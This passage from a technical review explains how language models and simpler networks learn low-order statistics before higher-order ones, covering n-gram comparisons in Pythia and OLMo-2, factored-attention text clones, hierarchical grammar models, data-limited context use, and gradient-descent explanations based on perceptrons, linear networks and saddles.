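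The five runs were most alike almost exactly when they matched the unigram distribution. They then grew less alike until they approached the 5-gram distribution, and more alike for the rest of training. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) reports a similar pattern in Pythia, where models with different random seeds became more alike as they moved from uniform guesses to word frequencies, then diverged sharply between steps 256 and 2,000. The models all learn the same word frequencies but can apparently start using context in several ways. The differences are modest, however, since the correlation between any two models in the GPT-2 runs stayed above 0.95 after step 1,000.

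Chang and colleagues also asked what determines when a model learns a particular token in a particular context. They counted the token as learned once its loss had fallen halfway from chance to its lowest value. The token's overall frequency explained 76% of the variation in timing, and its 5-gram probability added only 0.1 percentage points. 5-gram probability mattered more for the loss at the end of training, where it added 32.5 percentage points to the 27% explained by frequency.

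The researchers point out a flaw in the halfway measure. They looked at 122 tokens that had very low 5-gram probabilities but appeared to be among the first learned. In 89% of these cases, the loss reached its minimum within the first 1,000 steps and then rose substantially. The model never learned to predict these tokens well, but the measure counted a slight dip in their loss during the unigram phase as learning. For such tokens, the early date reflects when the unigram phase occurs more than when the model can predict the token from its context.

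### Testing on text sampled from n-gram predictors

Belrose and colleagues tested Pythia in 2024 with a version of the deletion experiments they had run on images. They generated maximum-entropy samples of 2,049 tokens each from unigram and bigram predictors built on the Pile. The unigram text has the right word frequencies but no meaningful order. In the bigram text, each token depends only on the one before it, so neighbouring words fit together but whole sentences don't make sense.

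The loss on such text measures how closely a model matches the predictor that generated it. If q is the predictor and p is the model, the average loss is

loss = entropy of q + KL(q‖p)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far p's probabilities are from q's. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. The entropy of q doesn't depend on the model, so any change in the loss during training is a change in the divergence.

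The loss fell steeply at first and reached a low between steps 64 and 256. It then rose until about step 1,024 and fell again, a pattern the group called "double descent". The low on unigram text came before the low on bigram text, as the distributional simplicity bias predicts. Changing the random seed made very little difference to the curves. A much longer warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate gradually increases, had no consistent effect on their shape.

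A natural explanation for the rise is that shuffled text becomes harder to predict once a model has learned to predict words that form phrases and sentences. The second fall is more surprising, since the models were still getting better at predicting real text. Belrose's group suggested that the models had learned to use the context to identify what kind of text they were given.

Measuring loss at each token position can test this idea. If a model predicts from stored word frequencies, its loss on shuffled (unigram) text should be about the same at the tenth token as at the thousandth. But if it has to detect that the text is shuffled, its loss should fall as it reads more of the sequence. Belrose's group measured this at six checkpoints of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. Early in training, the loss was the same at all positions. By step 1,000, the loss on unigram text had started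 to decline with position, and the decline was larger after step 8,000. On bigram text, a decline appeared only after step 8,000.

The first low in the loss therefore comes from corpus statistics stored in the weights, while the later improvement depends on the context. The timing is less certain, because the overall loss on bigram text began its second fall around step 1,024, well before the checkpoints show any in-context learning on that text. Six checkpoints are too few to settle the timing, and Belrose's group describe their evidence as correlational.

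Later models probably use both kinds of statistic on this text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion different pairs, and a sequence of about 2,000 tokens contains only a tiny fraction of them, so a model could hardly learn the bigram frequencies of the Pile from it. The model more likely infers from the context that only neighbouring words are related, then relies on bigram frequencies already in its weights.

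Unlike in larger models, the loss in smaller models tended to rise again late in training. The researchers speculate that all models learn low-order statistics first and that more sophisticated features later displace them, but that larger models are better able to keep both. On text sampled from trigram and 4-gram predictors, the loss never rose, although on trigram text it levelled off at about the point where the other two curves began to rise. This is probably because such text is closer to real text, so learning about real text harms the predictions less.

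In-context learning can explain much less of the result in Michaelov's test, because each context was only part of a sentence and gave the model little text to estimate statistics from. The successive peaks in that study must therefore mostly reflect statistics learned from the training corpus.

### What resemblance to an n-gram predictor shows

The sequence of peaks means that the models first moved towards predictions that they later moved away from. A model could improve without doing this. If training only strengthened a model's final preferences, starting from uniform guesses, its correlation with each n-gram predictor would stay roughly constant, because correlation ignores the overall scale of the log-probabilities.

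A peak shows only that the model resembled that n-gram predictor more closely then than at other times, not that it was behaving like one. For unigrams the resemblance was nearly complete, but by the later peaks the fit of the regression had dropped considerably. The n-gram scores also overlap. In Chang's data, for example, the correlation between a token's log-frequency and its 5-gram log-probability was 0.63. When a five-word sequence is missing from the corpus, its "5-gram" score is a shorter n-gram's score with a penalty.

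The later peaks are also weaker evidence about statistical order than they may seem, because a model can come to resemble a trigram predictor without using any third-order statistic. Longer n-grams are rarer too, so the same peaks would appear if networks simply learned frequent patterns first, as Biderman and colleagues suggest they might.

A model can move away from an n-gram predictor without forgetting its statistics. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, compared Pythia's predictions with n-gram distributions they had counted in Wikipedia text. The divergence from the unigram distribution was lowest at step 256 for the 410-million-parameter model and at step 128 for the 1-billion-parameter model, and then rose. Step 256 is less than 0.2% of the way through Pythia's 143,000 training steps. Both steps fall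 within the range in which Belrose's group saw the first low in the loss, although the two groups used different text.

Wang's group also trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity. The probes could still recover token frequencies long after the model's predictions had diverged from them. To check that the probes were not just memorising a number for each token, the researchers subtracted the score of a second probe trained on randomly assigned values. They acknowledge that a successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it.

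Finished models also retain frequency information. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) reports that a single direction encodes token frequencies in the released weights of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models. In Pythia, this encoding was absent before training and present within a few thousand steps. Other researchers have found a small part of the network that predicts word pairs (bigrams) and also forms early in training. These findings fit Michaelov's regression, in which word frequency continues to affect predictions after the unigram phase. They also make it plausible that a late model could return to stored frequencies in some contexts, as Pythia seems to do on shuffled text.

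### Evidence from larger open models

Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model is the largest in these n-gram comparisons. Two 2026 studies examined related questions using OLMo-2, a family of open models with public checkpoints and up to 32 billion parameters.

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, estimated how much of the information in a model's representations concerns the current token alone, and how much concerns sequences of two, three or four tokens. These short sequences accounted for most of the information in models with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The smallest model had more information about single tokens and less about context than the other two, which matches Michaelov's finding that small models stay closer to short n-grams. Across 47 fully trained models from several families, those with a smaller share of single-token information tended to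 do better on standard benchmarks. The study did not measure the order in which the models began to use this information.

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, did study the order of learning, but with factual questions instead of n-grams. One question asks whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is, but the OLMo-2 training data mentions France about three times as often, so a model that picks the name it has seen more often will get the answer wrong. At each checkpoint, they tested how well three things predicted the model's choices: how often it had seen each name so far, which name came first in the question, and the correct answer.

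The first models had 163 million parameters and were trained on ordinary text with a small number of worked comparisons mixed in. They initially chose the more frequent name, then favoured a name because of its position in the question, and finally chose the correct one. The frequency phase peaked at step 200 and had faded by step 1,000, however many worked comparisons the data contained. The later phases did depend on that number. With too few comparisons, the models kept favouring a position and never learned to choose the correct name, while with many they skipped the position phase.

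The researchers then changed the frequencies. In natural text, a few countries appear very often and most appear rarely. When the researchers selected text that mentioned all countries about equally often, the frequency phase became much weaker, and it nearly disappeared when they also evened out the worked comparisons. The models also learned the correct answers sooner. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing a simple statistic of the corpus changed the phase that seemed to depend on it. With natural frequencies, some of the preference lasted, and late in training the models were still more accurate when the correct answer was the more frequent name.

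The same three phases appeared in the OLMo-2 model with 32 billion parameters, which had trained without any added comparisons. The phases came in the same order across the OLMo-2 family, but some were missing for some tasks and model sizes. The earliest OLMo-2 checkpoint that Chan and colleagues used was from step 1,000. By that step, the frequency phase had ended in their small models, and Pythia had long since moved away from the unigram distribution. Where the frequency phase is missing in OLMo-2, it may never have happened, or it may have ended before the first checkpoint.

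## Does the order hold for relations among many or distant words?

N-gram comparisons become impractical beyond about five tokens, because most longer sequences are too rare to count. Lengthening an n-gram also increases both the number of tokens and the distance between them, so other methods are needed to separate the two. One group of researchers has built text that limits how many tokens can be related, regardless of their positions. Others have used artificial grammars, which let them control how far apart related tokens are.

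### Networks that can relate only a few tokens

In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) used special networks instead of counting. These networks can't relate more than a set number of tokens. They were trained by masked language modelling, in which a network predicts a hidden token from the tokens on both sides. The researchers used them to produce clones of real text, then tested ordinary transformers on the clones.

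These networks use factored attention. In an ordinary attention head, the amount of information that flows from one position to another depends on the tokens themselves. In factored attention it depends only on the two positions. If s_j is the one-hot list for the token at position j, a layer of factored attention computes, for the hidden position i,

Σ_j A_ij V s_j

Here A_ij is a learned weight for the influence of position j on position i, and V is a learned table of how much each token adds to the score of each other token. The sum gives one score for every token that could fill the gap, and the network turns these scores into probabilities. Each term in the sum depends on one visible token and one candidate for the gap, so a single layer captures only interactions between two tokens.

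A second layer raises the limit to three. The first layer now computes a sum for every position j:

u_j = Σ_k A⁽¹⁾_jk V⁽¹⁾ s_k

The network squares each entry of u_j. Squaring a sum produces products of its terms, as in (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b², so the squared entries contain products of pairs of visible tokens. A skip connection, which carries a layer's input past the layer unchanged, adds the original token back in. The last layer then computes the scores:

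Σ_j A⁽²⁾_ij V⁽²⁾ (s_j + u_j²)

The s_j part gives two-token interactions, as before. The u_j² part combines two visible tokens with the candidate, which makes three.

Each further layer adds a squaring step and doubles the number of visible tokens in a product. A network with n layers has n − 1 squarings, so the limit is 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 tokens, or 3 for two layers, 9 for four and 33 for six. An appendix to the paper gives n + 1, which agrees only for one and two layers, but the repeated squaring supports the larger figure. The limit is on the number of tokens, which can be any distance apart in the sequence.

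An interaction is a term in the log-probability of a text that depends jointly on several tokens. It is not quite the same as a statistic of the same order, but the two are closely connected, because the most random (maximum-entropy) text with given statistics up to order k needs interactions among at most k tokens. Clones made with factored attention only approximate samples of such text, partly because a single layer has to use the same table V for every pair of positions.

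### Tests on the clones

In the main experiments, Rende's group trained networks with two, four and six layers of factored attention on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. To make a clone, they took 620 sequences of unseen text, each 128 tokens long, and rewrote them one token at a time, going through every sequence 20 times. At each step they hid a token, used the network to propose a replacement, and accepted or rejected it by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, a standard method for sampling from a distribution that one can score but not sample directly.

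The limits on interactions are visible in the samples. One from the two-layer network contains the words "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball". A fourth clone, which came from BERT, a standard transformer for masked language modelling, has no set limit on interactions, and its sentences are mostly grammatical.

The researchers then trained a new four-layer BERT-type model on the real stories and measured its loss on all four clones as training went on:

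| Clone | Most tokens that can interact | Loss of the BERT-type model |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 3 | Barely changes after 10,000 steps |
| Four layers | 9 | Falls until about 30,000 steps, then levels off |
| Six layers | 33 | Still falling at 100,000 steps |
| BERT | No set limit | Still falling at 100,000 steps |

Early in training the four curves were the same, which suggests, as with the image clones, that the model was not yet using the richer structure. This is weak evidence, because the loss hardly changed for the first 5,000 steps and the curves began to separate at around 6,000. The later part of the table is stronger evidence, because the model kept improving after 10,000 steps, but what it learned barely helped on text with only three-token interactions.

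The pattern was similar on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, for which the researchers used a vocabulary of only 500 tokens. The loss curves stayed close together for about 20 passes through the data. After about 60 passes, the loss levelled off on the clones with few interacting tokens and kept falling on the richest ones. A two-layer GPT-type model, which predicts the next token, gave the same result on TinyStories. Its loss on the simpler clones levelled off within 500 steps, while its loss on the richer ones fell throughout training. The model's own loss fell in a single smooth curve, so the researchers could not have seen the order of learning without the clones.

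Rende and colleagues admit that the clones may be imperfect, because the rewriting started from real stories and traces of the original text could remain after 20 passes. When they continued to 70 passes to check, the loss changed little. They also normalised the activity between layers for stability, which probably makes the limits on interactions inexact. Deeper networks have more weights, so the richer clones may copy even the pairwise statistics of the stories more accurately, and some of the difference between clones could come from their general quality.

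### Why the last layer learned first

Artificial data removes these doubts, because the experimenter knows which interactions it contains. Rende's group generated 25,600 sequences of 20 tokens in which tokens interact in groups of four, and trained networks with one, two and three layers of factored attention on them. The one-layer network's final loss matched that of the best possible two-token approximation, the two-layer network's matched that of the best three-token approximation, and the three-layer network reached the lowest possible loss.

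The three-layer network's loss first settled on a plateau at the two-token level, then on another at the three-token level, before falling to the minimum. The weights of the last layer changed first, those of the middle layer began to change as the network left the first plateau, and those of the first layer changed last.

The group explained the start of this sequence by writing down the equations of gradient descent for a two-layer network. To keep them manageable, they made every token a single number and asked the network to predict the number x₀ from the others. Its prediction is

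y₀ = Σ_j a_j (x_j + λ_j²), where λ_j = Σ_l B_jl x_l

The a_j are the weights of the last layer and the B_jl those of the first. If e is the error x₀ − y₀, gradient descent changes the weights at these rates, averaged over the data:

a_j: e (x_j + λ_j²)

B_kl: 2 e a_k λ_k x_l

Suppose all weights start at zero. Every λ is then zero, so the first layer's weights don't change. The skip connection gives the last layer direct access to the tokens, so its weights still change, and they settle at the values that best predict x₀ from pairwise correlations.

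In practice, weights start at small random values instead of exactly zero. If λ_k is a tiny multiple ε of x_k, the rate for the first layer becomes 2ε a_k times the average of e·x_k·x_l. That average measures whether the error left after pairwise learning is related to products of two tokens, which makes it a third-order statistic. If it is zero, as it is for Gaussian data with zero means, the first layer does not learn. Otherwise its weights can grow, but at a rate proportional to their size. Because they start tiny, they take a long time to affect the loss noticeably, and the loss stays on a plateau until they do.

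The rate also contains a_k, so in this model the first layer's learning depends on the last layer having learned something. In the earlier example of three coins, where no pair is correlated, neither layer would change if both started at zero.

The group acknowledges that these equations don't predict how long each plateau lasts or how many examples a network needs to learn each order. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* has since worked out the number of examples for a very simple image-denoising network. That number grows in proportion to the number of input variables for pairwise statistics, and at least as fast as the cube of the number of input variables for the fourth-order cumulant. If the two kinds of statistic come from correlated hidden causes, the number of examples needed for the fourth-order cumulant also grows only in proportion to the number of input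 variables.

### Distance in text from a grammar

Words far apart in a sentence are often related because they belong to the same larger phrase. Linguists describe this structure with context-free grammars, which are sets of rules for replacing one symbol with a string of others, regardless of what surrounds it. One rule might replace "sentence" with "noun phrase, verb phrase", and other rules would replace each of those in turn until only words are left.

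Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, used a simplified grammar with random rules, the Random Hierarchy Model. A text begins as one hidden symbol. A rule replaces it with s symbols from the next level down, each of which is replaced in the same way, and after L rounds the text has s^L visible tokens. Each level has v symbols, and each symbol has m equally likely replacements. No two symbols share a replacement, so a string of s tokens identifies the hidden symbol above it.

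With s = 2 and L = 3, a text has eight tokens. The last token shares a parent with the seventh, a grandparent with the fifth and sixth, and only the symbol at the top of the tree with the first four. Each extra level between two tokens adds more random choices of rule, which makes the correlation between the tokens m times weaker.

Weak correlations need more data to detect. If one estimates a correlation from P texts, the random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√P. When m is 8, each step up the tree makes the correlation 8 times weaker, so it takes 8² = 64 times as many texts for the correlation to stand out from the noise. Setting the two equal gives the number of texts needed to detect correlations that pass through ℓ levels:

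P_ℓ = v m^(2ℓ−1) / (1 − m/v^(s−1))

For v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2, the results are:

| Levels | Preceding tokens within reach | Texts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | About 340 |
| 2 | 3 | About 22,000 |
| 3 | 7 | About 1.4 million |

Cagnetta and Wyart trained transformers on training sets of many sizes to predict the last token. As the training set grew, the final loss fell in steps, roughly at the predicted sizes. When they gave the transformers fewer preceding tokens, the later steps disappeared, so those steps must have come from using more distant tokens.

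A predictor that simply counted whole texts would need far more data, because this grammar can produce about 67 million different ones. The networks can learn from less data by reconstructing the hidden symbols. Two pairs of tokens that come from the same hidden symbol have the same correlations with the last token, so a network can learn to treat them as interchangeable. It can then do the same with pairs of hidden symbols. Convolutional networks showed signs of this. Once their training sets reached roughly the predicted sizes, exchanging one group of tokens for another from the same hidden symbol no longer changed their internal activity.

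A network can therefore learn a relation that spans eight tokens one level at a time, rather than as an eighth-order statistic. At each level, it needs to learn only a relation among a few symbols, some of which it has already inferred. The number of visible tokens in a pattern can greatly overstate how hard the pattern is to learn.

### Later versions of the grammar models

The Random Hierarchy Model is much simpler than language because its tree always has the same shape and its rules are never ambiguous. Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, relaxed both assumptions by letting symbols expand into either two or three others. A network then has to work out which tokens belong together, and the same string can have several possible sources. They designed an algorithm that recovers the rules using only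 correlations between the top symbol and adjacent pairs or triples. The amount of data that convolutional networks and transformers needed matched the algorithm's. However, the task was to identify the top symbol, which is easier to analyse than predicting the next token, and every branch of the tree still had the same depth.

How much more data each extra level requires also depends on the network and on what it is trained to predict. Cagnetta, Favero and Sclocchi (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, found that convolutional networks improve faster with more data than transformers do on this kind of grammar, because convolutional networks combine neighbouring tokens and apply the same filters everywhere. Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026), in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, estimate that learning the hidden symbols at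 level ℓ by predicting masked tokens requires an amount of data equal to v·m^(ℓ+2). On that estimate, each extra level multiplies the data needed by m instead of m², or by 8 instead of 64 in the example. The requirement grows more slowly because a network that has learned the lower hidden symbols can use correlations with those symbols, which are stronger than correlations with visible tokens.

Korchinski and colleagues then trained networks to predict their own internal representations of other parts of the text instead of the tokens. Once a network has learned one level, it uses representations at that level as both inputs and targets, so the next level is no harder to learn. They proved that an algorithm of this kind needs about v·m³ texts however deep the tree is, apart from a logarithmic factor, and trained networks matched the m³ growth. Networks must still learn lower levels first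 because the higher ones are built from them. But the steep rise in the number of texts needed for more distant relations comes from having to predict individual tokens, and is not a fixed property of the data.

### Near before far within one training run

Cagnetta and Wyart found their steps by comparing models trained on different amounts of data, but the distributional simplicity bias is a claim about what happens during a single training run. Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, tested that claim with 16-token sequences from a similar grammar. They also made filtered versions of the data that left out the upper levels of the tree, so that tokens had their full correlations only within blocks of eight, four or two.

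They trained a transformer on the complete data to fill in masked tokens and tested it on the filtered versions throughout training. Its accuracy changed in steps as it learned correlations within small blocks first and within larger blocks later. For data like this, an algorithm called belief propagation gives the exact probability of every possible token. The researchers ran versions of the algorithm that used only part of the tree. As training progressed, the transformer's predictions matched those of each version in turn, from the shortest range to the longest.

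In these grammars, nearby tokens are also the most strongly related, so either distance or strength could set the order. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) separated the two in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*. In their artificial data, the next token depends on the previous 12, in three groups of four positions with different strengths of influence. Each earlier token contributes separately to the scores for the next one, so all the interactions involve just two tokens. A small transformer nevertheless learned in three stages, one for each group, beginning with the most influential. The same kind of stages appeared when the researchers reversed the ordering, so the most influential group did not have to be the nearest. When all three groups had equal influence, there were only two stages. Smaller training sets also led to fewer stages.

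Networks trained on natural text may therefore learn relations between nearby words before those between distant words because the nearby relations are stronger. The experiment also shows that a network can go through distinct stages without moving to a higher order of interaction.

Transformers learn some grammars without going through stages. *Unraveling Syntax* (Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio, 2025) trained small transformers to predict the next token on hand-made grammars, some of them recursive, meaning that a phrase can contain another phrase of the same kind. The paper divided each grammar into subgrammars, the sets of rules that produce particular kinds of phrase, and proved that the total loss is a sum of contributions from them. During training, all the contributions fell together, rather than those from the simpler subgrammars falling first.

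Schulz and colleagues attribute the contrast with Cagnetta and Wyart to two differences in the earlier work, where the grammars had no recursion and the models predicted only the last token. The findings may also be compatible, because a subgrammar is a type of phrase, not a range of distances. A network could learn the short-range patterns of every phrase type before the long-range patterns of any. However, the parallel curves are evidence against the idea that networks master small units completely before starting on the larger ones that contain them.

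The same study found that, on a grammar of nested parentheses, a model's error stayed low when the researchers lengthened the text without nesting it more deeply. The error grew when they added levels of nesting, even though the correct next-token probabilities were the same in both cases.

### How much context a given amount of data makes usable

Real text has no known tree, but one can still measure how correlations weaken with distance. Cagnetta and Wyart conjectured that the size of the training set limits how far back any language model can use context, however long its context window. They tested this on Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles, using character-level tokens. In the Shakespeare text, correlations fell as distance to the power −1.4. Doubling the usable distance should therefore take about seven times as much text (2^2.8). Transformers with short contexts stopped improving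 at the training-set sizes this rule predicts.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to ordinary tokens and used it to predict how fast a model's loss falls as its training data grows. The theory needs two measurements. The first, β, describes how quickly the strongest correlations between two tokens weaken with distance. In TinyStories, β is 0.88, so doubling the distance makes these correlations 2^0.88 ≈ 1.84 times weaker, and detecting them takes 1.84² ≈ 3.4 times as much data.

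The second is γ, which measures how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer. It is 0.325 in TinyStories. If a model soon makes good use of all the context within its reach, the part of the loss that more data can remove should be proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −γ/(2β). This exponent is −0.185 for TinyStories, so doubling the data should reduce this part of the loss by about 12%.

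GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models trained on TinyStories followed the prediction closely, as did GPT-2-style models on WikiText-103, where the exponent is −0.141. The loss curves for different context lengths also fell onto a single curve when the researchers rescaled them using β and γ, neither of which they had adjusted to fit the loss curves. But text is too varied to measure γ by counting, so they estimated it from trained models' predictions. Different kinds of model gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text.

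A model can use more distant tokens as it gets more data. In this theory, second-order statistics, the correlations between two tokens, determine when it can do so at every distance. The theory assumes that the model then quickly learns any more complicated relations within that range. Cagnetta and colleagues found support for this assumption at distances of up to 12 tokens, where the loss fell faster than the overall exponent requires.

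Even with the researchers' largest training sets, the models could use only a few tens of tokens of context, or a few sentences. In WikiText, correlations also weaken at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so the measured β applies only to the shorter range. Current language models train on trillions of tokens and can process more than 100,000 at a time. The researchers leave open whether the amount of data still limits the usable context at that scale.

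## Why does gradient descent find low-order statistics first?

Gradient descent moves the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss, and that rule doesn't refer to averages or correlations. If networks learn low-order statistics first, this tendency must come from how the rule interacts with the data and the starting weights. In the factored-attention equations of Rende and colleagues, for example, tiny starting weights delayed the learning of three-token relations. Other researchers have proposed explanations for classifiers, linear networks and image generators. Most are exact only for networks much simpler than those in use, and some predict a learning sequence that has little to do with whether a statistic is low-order or high-order.

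### A single neuron, one power at a time

Refinetti and colleagues derived the order for a perceptron, a single artificial neuron. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results to get λ, and passes λ through a smooth S-shaped function σ. Its task is to output the label y, +1 for one class and −1 for the other. In their artificial data, the first two inputs of each class are spread evenly over a rectangle, and the other inputs are noise. A straight line can separate the two rectangles perfectly, but it isn't the line you would draw from the class means alone.

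With a squared-error loss, gradient descent changes the weights w at a rate proportional to

E[(y − σ(λ)) σ′(λ) x]

where x is the list of inputs and σ′ is the slope of σ. The next step is to write σ and σ′ as power series in λ. Because λ is a weighted sum of the inputs, each extra power of λ brings in one more factor of w and one more input variable. The term without λ therefore contains averages of single inputs, the λ term contains averages of products of two, and the λ³ term contains averages of products of four. While the weights are small, the terms with the fewest factors of w dominate.

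The lowest term is proportional to E[yx]. If the two classes are equally common, E[yx] equals m, half the difference between their means. The weights therefore start by growing along m, and the neuron separates the classes by their means alone.

The next term works against this growth. It is proportional to Cw, where C is the table of second moments, and the weights settle where the two terms balance, so that Cw points along m. C combines the spread within each class, S, with the separation between the means. The separation part only ever contributes a multiple of m, so it affects the length of w but not its direction. The direction is

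w ∝ S⁻¹m

This is called Fisher's linear discriminant, and it reduces the weight on inputs that vary a lot within a class. For example, suppose two uncorrelated inputs have variances of 4 and 1 within each class, and the class means differ by 1 on each input. The difference in means gives both inputs the same weight, but Fisher's discriminant gives them weights in the ratio 0.25 to 1.

The λ² term adds nothing in this dataset, because the two classes have the same covariance and a symmetric shape, so means and covariances already determine everything in it. The λ³ term contains fourth moments, which mostly repeat lower-order information. What remains after subtracting that information is the fourth cumulant within the classes, K. If the data are only slightly non-Gaussian, it shifts the weights in the direction

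−S⁻¹K(w₁, w₁, w₁)

where w₁ is Fisher's discriminant, and K(w₁, w₁, w₁) is the list of numbers left after multiplying the four-way table K by w₁ three times. This shift turns the boundary towards the perfect line. When Refinetti's group used the plain fourth moment instead of the cumulant, the correction pointed the wrong way, which suggests that cumulants are the right quantities to track.

A simulated perceptron followed the same sequence, with a straight boundary throughout.

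The derivation relies on a power series that is accurate only for small λ. Refinetti and colleagues point out that in larger networks, whose internal features change during training, the corresponding series soon becomes inaccurate. But training on their most realistic CIFAR-10 clone matched training on the real data for far longer. The perceptron analysis therefore explains why a network would learn means and covariances first, but it can't explain most of the later sequence.

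### Expanding the loss in the data

Belrose and colleagues offered an argument that doesn't depend on the architecture. They expanded the loss in powers of the inputs instead of the weights. With a single input x that has mean μ, the average loss is

E[L(x)] = L(μ) + ½ L″(μ) E[(x − μ)²] + ⅙ L‴(μ) E[(x − μ)³] + …

With many inputs, the formula has a similar term for every product of inputs. Each term multiplies a statistic of the data by a derivative that measures how sensitive the network's loss is to that statistic. It follows that if the terms up to order k approximate the loss well, statistics above order k can hardly affect it.

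The further claim that low orders matter first rests on a plausibility argument. If every input lies between 0 and 1, products of more inputs tend to be smaller, and dividing by the factorials in the formula (2, 6, 24 and so on) shrinks the higher terms further. An untrained network's loss should therefore depend mainly on low orders. During training, the derivatives become correlated with the moments they multiply, so the higher terms can grow. Belrose's group find it natural to suppose that these terms grow roughly in order. They add that the low-order terms make up more of the loss at the start, so gradient descent plausibly reduces them first.

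The weakest step is the claim that higher-order terms are smaller. For images with 12,288 inputs, moving from second to third order multiplies the number of products by 12,288 (counting different orderings separately), while the factorial in the denominator only triples. Unless the terms largely cancel, the moments and derivatives would have to shrink by a factor of thousands from one order to the next for the claim to hold. Belrose's group expect the moments to shrink fast enough if the inputs are independent, but neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

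The argument also assumes that the derivatives are well behaved at the start of training. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It has a corner at zero, so it has no Taylor series there. A smooth function can approximate ReLU arbitrarily closely, but closer approximations have larger higher-order derivatives. Even if the low-order terms are the largest, gradient descent reduces the loss fastest where the slope is steepest, which may not be where the largest terms are.

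Small weights could supply part of what is missing. Each derivative of a neuron's output with respect to an input adds another factor of that input's weight, so small weights make the higher derivatives small. Low powers dominated in the perceptron for the same reason.

### Linear networks learn strong patterns first

The best-understood sequence of learning has a different cause. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) studied networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear function between them. Such a network computes only linear functions of its input, but its learning is nonlinear because its output depends on the product of the two layers.

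What this network learns depends on the table of correlations between inputs and outputs. A standard operation, the singular value decomposition, splits the table into independent modes, each of which links one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs. The mode's strength s measures how strong the link is. Saxe and colleagues assumed that the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and that the starting weights are small and already lined up with the modes. Let a and b be the weights that carry one mode through the first and second layers. They change at these rates, where τ is a time constant:

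τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

If a and b start out equal, the strength the network has learned so far, u = ab, obeys

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

and the solution, starting from u₀, is

u(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀)

Growth is slow while u is tiny, then fast, and slow again as u approaches s. The mode reaches half its final strength at

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1)

Take two modes with strengths 3 and 1, and let u₀ = 0.001 and τ = 1. The strong mode reaches half strength at about t = 1.33 and the weak one at about t = 3.45. The loss in this table is half the sum of the squared errors of the two modes:

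| Time | Strong mode (final value 3) | Weak mode (final value 1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.007 | 3.99 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 |

When the strong mode is half learned, the weak one has reached only 1.4% of its final value. Smaller starting weights delay both modes and widen the gap between them. With u₀ at one millionth, the strong and weak modes reach half strength at times of about 2.49 and 6.91, and the loss stays nearly flat for longer between its two drops.

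Every entry in the correlation table is the average product of one input and one output, so both modes are second-order. The network learns them one after the other only because one is stronger. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern in a linear network trained on a small table of living things and their features. The network learns broad distinctions, such as animals versus plants, before fine ones, such as dogs versus cats.

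The sequence also depends on having two layers. With a single layer and the same uncorrelated inputs, the equation would be τ du/dt = s − u, and every mode would reach half its final strength at about t = 0.69, whatever that strength was. In the two-layer network, each layer's weight multiplies the other's growth rate, so a small difference in strength can produce a long delay between modes.

Saxe's formula agreed reasonably well with simulations of linear networks that started from small random weights. It also came close for a nonlinear network on the same task, although Saxe and colleagues caution that this agreement probably depends on the task.

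### How saddles produce plateaus

The flat stretches in these loss curves occur near saddles, which are settings of the weights where the gradient is zero but moving the weights in certain directions would still lower the loss. In the example above, training starts close to a saddle where both modes are zero. At another saddle, the network has learned the strong mode but none of the weak one. The gradient is tiny near a saddle, so the weights move slowly, and the loss hardly changes until they have moved far enough in a downhill direction.

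*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) explains why many kinds of network have such saddles. Suppose a network with one hidden unit has learned all it can. Adding a second unit with all its weights at zero doesn't change the network's output. The gradient for the new unit's outgoing weight is zero because the unit's output is zero, and the gradient for its incoming weights is zero because its outgoing weight is zero. The small network's best solution is therefore also a point where the larger network's gradient is zero, usually a saddle.

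If two hidden units have identical weights, gradient descent gives them identical updates, so they act as one unit. A wide network can therefore behave like a narrow one for a long time. Zhang and colleagues describe training as a cycle in which the network leaves one saddle, effectively gains a unit, and approaches the next saddle. The unit may be a neuron, a convolutional filter or an attention head.

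They found two mechanisms that can bring in one unit or mode at a time. In linear networks the data do it, through the differences in strength. In linear self-attention, a simplified form of attention, it is the random starting weights. The core of the second mechanism is an equation of the form dv/dt = v², whose solution is

v(t) = 1 / (1/v₀ − t)

If one head starts at 0.010 and another at 0.009, the second is only at about 0.08 when the first reaches 1, so a 10% difference has grown to a factor of about twelve.

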